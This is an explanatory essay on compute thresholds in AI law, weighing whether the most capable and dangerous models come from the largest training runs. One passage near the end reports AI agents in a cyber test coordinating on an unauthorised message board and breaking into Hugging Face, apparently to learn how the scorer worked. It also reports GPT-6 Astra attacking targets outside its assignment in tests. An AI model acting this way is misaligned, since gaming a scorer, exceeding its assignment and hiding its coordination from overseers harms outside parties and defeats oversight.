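# Whether the most dangerous AI systems will keep coming from the largest training runs

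## What compute thresholds do, and three versions of the claim

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used to train an AI model, above which a law or policy places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Union, California and New York have each put one into law. Supporters reason that the most capable models could do the most damage and have tended to come from the largest training runs, and that officials can measure the size of a training run far more easily than the danger of a model. Critics answer that researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a dangerous model will eventually fall below any threshold a legislature picks. Defenders reply that the largest developers use those discoveries too, so the models most in need of scrutiny will still come from the largest training runs. Some of this disagreement is real, and some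 comes from confusing three claims that need to be judged separately.

### Counting the operations

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The figure is a total for the whole training process, not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need more than 50,000 weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

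For most language models there is a quick way to estimate the total. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. It takes part in about four more operations while the training program works backwards to find out how the parameter should change. That makes six, and so:

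training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same formula, for large models that use all their parameters on every token. They also give a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. A provider may use any method it believes is accurate within 30%. Because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error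 of this size matters only for models very close to one of them.

Training with more compute has tended to produce better models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, code and other data, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text or code that the developer held back from training, so lower is better. More compute lets developers train a bigger model, which has room for more patterns, on more text, which contains more patterns, including rare ones. Researchers have found the resulting fall in loss regular enough to plot as a curve, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Models with lower loss have usually been better at tasks as well, because predicting the next line of a chemistry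 paper or a half-written program takes some knowledge of chemistry or programming. But capability changes less regularly than loss. Heim and Koessler note that performance on some tasks has got worse with scale, in certain cases before recovering, and that on others it has seemed to jump.

Post-training is any training that comes after that. Developers train the model on worked examples or human ratings, or by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards successful attempts. This shapes the model's behavior and adds skills. It also uses compute, which raises the question of whether a legal total should include it.

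### The lines now in law

The EU's threshold is the lowest of the three. Under its AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act classifies any model with such capabilities as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated as at July 27, 2026, still has that figure. A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since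 August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The EU's threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so a provider can contest it. The provider has to show that its model, exceptionally, falls short of the most advanced ones, and it must meet the obligations while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

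California's threshold is ten times higher and is part of a legal definition. The state's SB 53, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer, and must publish a short transparency report when releasing the model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

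The heavier duties fall only on a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarise its risk assessments with each release, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A company with little revenue could therefore train the largest model in the world and have to provide California with little more than the transparency report and the incident reports. A company with high revenue that stops training a model at 9 × 10^25 has no duties for that model. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25, is well above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

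New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, then signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill as a senator introduced it in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has California's 10^26 definition and $500 million test and much the same duties in each tier, but allows 72 hours for incident reports where California allows 15 days. The December version also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The January bill has no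 such clause, so a distilled model counts only if it reaches 10^26 operations itself.

Rules and proposals also differ on which compute counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the scaling laws they rely on describe pretraining and because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, which would require constant recounting. They add that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew of. Those figures are from 2024 and may be out of date. California's total and the one in the New York bill also include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that the developer then discards. For distillation,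 however, it excludes the compute used to train the parent model. A developer that trains on the answers of a 10^26 model would therefore count the compute used to generate those answers and train its own model, but not the compute used to train the 10^26 model.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote just after the EU had adopted its compute threshold. A US executive order, since revoked, had introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023. They argue that regulators need an easy test to pick out the models worth examining, and that no other available measure does this as well as compute. They do not argue that compute measures danger. They compare the test with the way the US Environmental Protection Agency handles contaminated sites, where officials first check whether a concentration exceeds a set level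 and carry out a full assessment only if it does.

Much of their case is about timing. A developer has to reserve chips and budget before a large run begins, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take and can tighten its security before there is a model to steal. An evaluation of the model's capabilities comes too late for that. Outsiders can check the compute figure too, since a cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the developer's data or designs.

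Compute thresholds also spare small developers, because large training runs are expensive. If an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price Heim and Koessler themselves call optimistic, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and experiments. Few university groups or start-ups spend that much. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this protection weakens as chips get cheaper.

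Most of the dispute is about another of Heim and Koessler's arguments, that a developer cannot easily evade a compute threshold. A company that wants to look harmless on a benchmark can train its model to do badly on it and keep the underlying skill. If it cuts its training compute instead, it gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler add the condition that this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". As architectures and algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler describe this as natural progress and not circumvention, which seems fair as a judgement on the developer's motives, but the regulator still misses a model that falls below the threshold for this reason.

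Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.9 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.73. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the last link, which depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler write that some models trained with a great deal of compute will pose little danger, and that some trained with little compute could be very dangerous. They conclude that compute should determine which models get a closer look, while evaluations of the models themselves should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

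The alternatives also have problems. Capability evaluations track risk better, but they are expensive, easier to game and can be run only once a model exists. Effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date) would account for better methods, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure the gain. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

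### Three claims that sound alike

One reading of "the most dangerous models come from the largest training runs" is the relative claim that, at any given time, the most dangerous models are among those trained with the most compute. This would justify a compute threshold that moves with the frontier. The claim doesn't specify how many of the largest runs it covers, so anyone testing it has to choose a number, such as the top five or the top fifty.

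The fixed-line claim is that models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, such as 10^26, include all the dangerous ones. A statute that sets a numerical threshold relies on something close to this claim, at least until someone updates the number. The harm claim is that most of the harm from dangerous capabilities comes from frontier models, not from cheaper models that reach the same level later. Someone who accepts the harm claim can see dangerous capabilities appear in models below the line without much alarm, because most of the harm will already have happened.

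The relative claim can be true while the fixed-line claim is false, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model today needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training before it can break into hospital networks unaided, and that the law sets its line at 10^26. One leading developer can afford such a run, and its model is above the line. Now suppose that training methods improve so that each year the same result takes a third of the compute. Two years later, the hospital skill takes only about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leader has by then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is by far the most dangerous in existence, so the relative claim is true. But a smaller firm has trained a model that can also break into hospital networks, using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the legal limit. The fixed-line claim is now false, because the same improvement in methods that strengthened the leader's model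 also brought the compute needed for the hospital skill below the legal line.

With a steady rate of improvement, one can work out how long a fixed line lasts. If a dangerous capability takes C FLOP today, the line is at L, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then:

years until the capability fits under the line = ln(C / L) / ln(g)

With the numbers above, a line at 10^26 lasts about seven and a half months, and one at 10^25 lasts about two years and nine months. Lowering the line tenfold adds roughly two years from any starting point, as long as methods keep improving by 3x a year. Either line could last longer, since somebody still has to know the better methods and choose to train such a model. The calculation also assumes that the capability stays equally dangerous, which matters for the harm claim. Hospitals may have spent those two years using the leader's model to find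 and fix security holes in their networks, in which case the smaller firm's model would arrive too late to do much harm. But they may not have, and the smaller firm may publish its model for anyone to download.

The laws mix these claims. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission states in its guidelines that this is not a fixed level. The standard is therefore relative, but it has a fixed number attached until the Commission amends it. The smaller firm in the example would exceed 10^25 and have to notify the Commission, but it could then plausibly argue that its model is two years behind the frontier and should not count. California's legislators wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them, and they told a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition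 of a frontier model. They also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. They were relying on something like the harm claim but did not expect it to hold forever.

### The cost of a miss

For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake than catching a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to file a notification and pay for an evaluation, which can show that the model needs no further measures. But a dangerous model that the threshold misses isn't evaluated, and there is no later stage at which anyone would routinely notice the danger. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but this helps only if someone has already spotted the problem. California only encourages frontier developers to report safety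 incidents involving their smaller models, and it places no duties on a company that has never started a run above 10^26.

California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If examining a model cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the examination would be worth the money whenever it had more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing a billion-dollar incident. A regulator should accept many needless examinations at those odds. Dangerous models below a compute threshold are therefore strong evidence against using one, while harmless models above it are only weak evidence.

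The argument does not justify setting the threshold arbitrarily low. Heim and Koessler warn that lowering it covers more start-ups and academic groups and gives officials more reports to read, and an office with thousands of notifications may overlook the one that matters. A later evaluation can correct the threshold's mistakes only if it tests for the right thing. If it tests only whether a model is among the most advanced, as the EU's procedure for contesting the presumption largely does, it can exempt a model that is well behind the frontier but still able to do serious harm.

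## Have the most capable and dangerous models been the largest training runs?

Past models provide limited evidence on the relative claim, because leading developers rarely publish their compute totals and outsiders have to estimate them. Danger is also harder to measure than general capability, which makes capability the better starting point. If the most capable models had not come from large runs, there would be little reason to expect the most dangerous ones to.

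### Estimating totals that developers keep private

Most of the public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch calculates these figures in several ways. For Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco, it gets 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the known parameter count and dataset size.

For other models, the evidence is about hardware. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, these chips would perform about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. In practice, chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they averaged a third of full speed, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to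 Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

A weaker method is to infer compute from a model's performance. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25, comes from the model's benchmark scores, and Epoch marks it as low-precision. Such estimates can't be used to test whether capability correlates with compute, because they depend on the assumption that it does.

The training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is less certain than GPT-4's. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and says it has better evidence for those numbers than for a FLOP total. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the low ends of the two ranges give about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends about 5.7 × 10^26. tmychow's essay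 *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP and falls inside that range.

For several other leading models, estimates give only an upper bound on training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also judges that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

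The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. A later Epoch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists that model at 167.

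| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | highest ECI score, 125.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) and o3 (OpenAI), both 2025 | less than about 6 × 10^25 each | state of the art, according to Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | roughly 1 to 6 × 10^26 | widely seen as disappointing, according to Transformer |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 (xAI, February and July 2025) | about 4.6 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 not markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer |
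| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | very likely less than GPT-4.5 | highest ECI score, 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, November 2025) | not disclosed | ECI score of 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | not disclosed | ECI score of 167 |

### The biggest runs of 2025 were not the best models

By these estimates Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and more than eight times as much as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet it was not far ahead of everything else in the summer of 2025, which it should have been if capability simply followed compute. Transformer reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were both smaller. Grok 4 may have been narrowly ahead on some tests when it came out, but GPT-5 followed within about a month. Epoch puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4,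 and the compute of GPT-5 below that of GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 probably set its record with a good deal less compute than Grok 4 used.

The history of the ECI record fits this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous AI writer's page of comments that is still growing, breaks the record down by company. In this account, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and overtook the others, and for a while OpenAI's trend nearly matched the industry's. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025, and its models took the lead. But the largest training runs with a public estimate in 2025 were xAI's.

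Epoch AI notes that the largest models have not always been the best. Its example is Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta that did not clearly beat the best models from competing companies. Because of this, Epoch AI says, the training compute of the best models had grown far more slowly than that of the very largest models, which had been growing about fivefold a year.

One explanation is that xAI spent more on chips and less on working out how to use them. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Other companies ran many small experiments to find better training methods before committing to a large run. Heim and Koessler assumed a fixed architecture and training algorithm when they argued that less compute means a worse model, but those differ between companies.

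When the method stays roughly the same, more compute still helps. tmychow shows this with a natural experiment. In 2024 Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta's methods can't have improved much in that time, so the differences between the models come mostly from compute, and one can plot benchmark scores against it. Extending that relationship to ten times GPT-4's compute predicts scores that GPT-4.5 matched or beat. The relationship may not hold exactly for OpenAI's models, but it suggests that the extra compute improved GPT-4.5 about as much as expected, and that the model disappointed people because they compared it with models whose developers had found better ways to use their compute.

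### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI says GPT-5 broke this pattern mainly because the returns to post-training had changed.

Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these techniques, tripling the post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute, but added only about 2% to the total compute.

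Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose that a model like GPT-4.5 takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with older techniques. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance. The total cost would fall from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. Epoch warns that the estimate rests on limited data and that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

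This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt many tasks, and each attempt is slower and more expensive with a larger model. Developers also need many trial runs to get the method right, and suitable tasks take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, although Epoch isn't sure how much that mattered.

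OpenAI was short of chips as well. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size expected from the old pattern, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He said that tying up about half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

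These comparisons cover only the final training run, and counting the experiments that led up to it changes the results. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 to develop, though less to train. A regulator who looked only at final runs would have seen the training compute for OpenAI's flagship model fall and missed the growth in research compute.

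### Whether the largest runs have started to grow again

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Post-training could improve models with little extra compute because it was a small part of the total, but it was growing too fast to stay small. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute reaches 10% after four months and equals it after eight. Tripling post-training then doubles the total compute, and tripling it again adds far more. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this. You was more cautious about the largest sizes, and did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

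GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 without a public compute figure, so Epoch's prediction remains unconfirmed, but there is indirect evidence for it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining loss for the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the graph as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so.

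Falling loss does not show that training runs have grown, because a developer can also lower loss with better data or a better architecture while using the same compute. Lower loss also does not always make a model more useful. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and its writer continued to use mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

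In March 2026, a misconfigured website exposed drafts of Anthropic's announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the drafts described Mythos as very expensive to run and larger than the company's Opus models, until then its most powerful. Training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute, so this hints that Mythos was a larger training run than the Opus models. But the drafts did not give the total compute, and if Mythos uses only some of its parameters on each token, the compute would have grown by less than its size suggests.

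Money is no longer much of an obstacle to larger training runs. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler used, about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, that would pay for about 140 runs of that size. Most of the money goes to other things, such as serving customers, and real runs cost more. But a company with that budget could afford a run of 10^27 FLOP, and it would be surprising if nobody had trained a model larger than Grok 4 by the end of 2026.

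### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In a rare disclosure about its training runs, Anthropic said in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The Chinese financial newswire Cailianshe (财联社) reported the statement on December 5 in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

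If the statement is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch attributes to Grok 3 or Grok 4, which were already more than a year old. The statement is stronger evidence than anything in the table above, because Anthropic knows its own totals and Epoch has to estimate them. It also makes the falling loss curves weaker evidence of bigger runs. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it too has fallen over time. Part of that fall may come from one or two large models such as Mythos, and part from runs that grew but stayed under 10^26. But a company can evidently lower its loss a lot without routinely making runs above 10^26.

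The statement does not name the models, but "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26. Mythos is the obvious candidate, in which case the most capable Claude model may also have been the largest. "Advanced the frontier" could mean that a model was the best in the world overall, or that it set a record on coding but trailed in other areas. The statement also covers only released models, and a company's most capable system may be one it uses internally.

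It also does not explain how Anthropic counted. A total for pretraining alone could be well below one that includes reinforcement learning, as California's definition does. If Anthropic trained a smaller model partly on the outputs of a larger one, the smaller model's total could be below 10^26 even though much of its ability came from a run above that level. The European Commission's guidelines would exclude the larger model's training compute in that case, so even a careful count under those guidelines might not show that the smaller model depended on the larger run.

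Anthropic's number is also hard to interpret without its rivals' numbers, and the only recent public figure for them comes from a political argument. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, has been campaigning against a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He says that Anthropic wrote the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. On November 30 he warned that the threshold would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, but does not name those models or give a source for the figure.

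The two figures may both be right. OpenAI, Google or xAI may have trained models with around 10^27 FLOP while Anthropic kept up with less than a tenth of that. But if the 10^27 figure is meant to describe all leading models, including Anthropic's, it is more than ten times too high for some of them. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since a company whose best models use less than 10^26 FLOP can more easily defend a threshold of 10^25, and an opponent of that threshold would want leading models to be as far above it as possible. Anthropic's number deserves more weight because Anthropic was describing its own training runs, while the 10^27 figure has no stated basis.

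The disclosure counts against the fixed-line claim whatever the rivals' totals turn out to be. If Anthropic's account is accurate and it counted compute roughly as California does, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are not frontier models under California's law, and the duties attached to releasing a frontier model do not apply to them. Anthropic would still have duties as a company if it has trained any model above the line, but a developer that had trained only the smaller models would have none.

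### Dangerous capabilities

Developers of leading models test them for dangerous skills and sort the results into levels. On OpenAI's scale, a model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm considerably easier, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. Anthropic applies stronger safeguards to models from ASL-3 upward on its own scale.

Biology was the first risk to prompt stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, also as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, as its first at the High level for biology. Neither company has said how much compute its system took, but Transformer counts Claude Opus 4 among the models smaller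 than Grok 4. So the first Claude model to need Anthropic's stricter safeguards for biology was probably not the largest model of its time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treats the programming model as the company's first at the High level in cyber security, again as a precaution. Its compute is unknown. The leaked drafts about Claude Mythos appeared the following month and, according to The Decoder, described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Mythos is the strongest example for defenders of compute thresholds, because Anthropic's largest known model was also, by the company's own account, the most dangerous in the world at one important skill. But being "larger than Opus" does not mean it was larger than Grok 4 or whatever OpenAI was training at the time.

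GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names it as the first model at the Critical level for cyber security. Before its release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, examined a version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs of a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, without being asked to, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra also had one of the highest capability scores yet recorded, so capability and danger rose together. OpenAI hasn't published the figure needed to tell whether training compute rose too.

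These levels are a rough guide to which models are dangerous. Each company sets its own thresholds and largely runs its own tests, and companies made several of the decisions above as a precaution because the tests were inconclusive. A company that tests less or sets higher thresholds will report fewer dangerous models, so the absence of a Grok model from the list is only weak evidence that Grok was safer than its competitors.

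The worst known incident of the year shows another limit. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes an earlier episode in May, in which OpenAI models hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other.

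OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, and the figure would explain only part of what happened. The models needed enough skill to break in, which large training runs presumably helped provide. But the incident also depended on inference compute and security, because OpenAI ran more than a thousand copies at once in an environment that failed to keep them apart or contain them. The same models could have run in a sealed environment without anyone outside the company noticing. At most, officials could have used a training-compute threshold to identify the models in advance as worth watching.

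### How far down the list one has to go

The most capable model has not always been the one with the largest training run, so the simplest version of the relative claim is false. In 2025, GPT-4.5 performed worse than models with smaller training runs, and Grok 4 was not clearly better than them. There is less evidence about danger. The case of Claude Opus 4 suggests that the most dangerous model also need not come from the largest run, but the evidence does not cover most of the other models.

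The weaker claim, that the most capable and dangerous models have been among the largest training runs, has held up better, provided "among the largest" is read loosely. If officials in the summer of 2025 had examined every model within a factor of ten of the largest known run, Grok 4, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would have been above it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which Epoch places somewhere below 6 × 10^25, could have fallen on either side. A factor of twenty-five would have lowered the threshold to GPT-4's level. Most of that summer's leading models would probably have been above that, though Epoch's bounds do not guarantee it.

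The same exercise for late 2026 depends almost entirely on undisclosed numbers. If the largest run is around 10^27 FLOP, a threshold ten times lower is 10^26, and the Claude models that Anthropic described fall below it. It is not clear that ranking models by size instead would support the claim. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. If that was about right, a Claude model that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP was not among the ten largest in the world. If other developers have also been using less than 10^26, there may be only a handful of larger models, and the same Claude model could still be in the top ten.

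The 10^25 threshold in European law and in the bill that Sacks opposes would be a hundredth of the largest run if his figure is right. It is the only threshold now in law or under discussion that could have covered the models in Anthropic's statement, though it sounds very low for a rule meant to single out the frontier and might well cover many harmless models. Anthropic knows whether it covers all the models in the statement, and the Commission may know too if the company has filed the notifications that European law requires, but the public has only an upper bound on their training compute.

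## Why efficiency gains can raise the frontier instead of shrinking the largest runs

Leading developers sometimes train smaller models than their rivals and still come out ahead, as GPT-5's smaller run and Anthropic's disclosure suggest. Defenders of compute thresholds can still expect the largest runs to matter because of how developers may use better methods. A developer that needs only a third of the compute for the same capability can match last year's best model with less compute. It can also keep or increase its compute budget and train a better model than anyone has had before. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* assumed that leading companies would do the latter. If they do, new dangers will probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute, and governments could raise the threshold whenever tests of the models above it found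 nothing dangerous.

### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this reasoning into a simple model. A developer converts money into operations, and operations into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h gives how many operations the investment buys, which depends on hardware prices, and f_a gives the performance a developer gets from them, which depends on its algorithms. Both functions improve over time. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

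Every such improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given investment buys, for the richest developer as well as the poorest (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a skill they call Capability X. After one round of improvement, only the largest investor can train a model that has it. After a second round a mid-sized company can too, and after a third so can an individual, but by then the largest investor's models perform far better. They expect most dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order, because such capabilities probably require high performance.

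The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all learn about new methods at the same time, and that they can use only models they trained themselves. Under those assumptions, the leader stays ahead without increasing its compute because it started with more.

### What happens if the leader stops scaling

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the same result takes a third of the compute it took the year before. A leader trains its first model with 10^26 FLOP and makes its runs five times larger every year, while a smaller developer stays at 10^25 FLOP. Each year the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold (3 × 5) and the smaller developer's grows 3-fold. (With a fixed dollar budget, the smaller developer would do somewhat better, since chips also get cheaper.) The table shows effective compute in FLOP, with the methods of year 0 as the reference.

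| Year | Leader that scales fivefold a year | Leader that stays at 10^26 | Developer that stays at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
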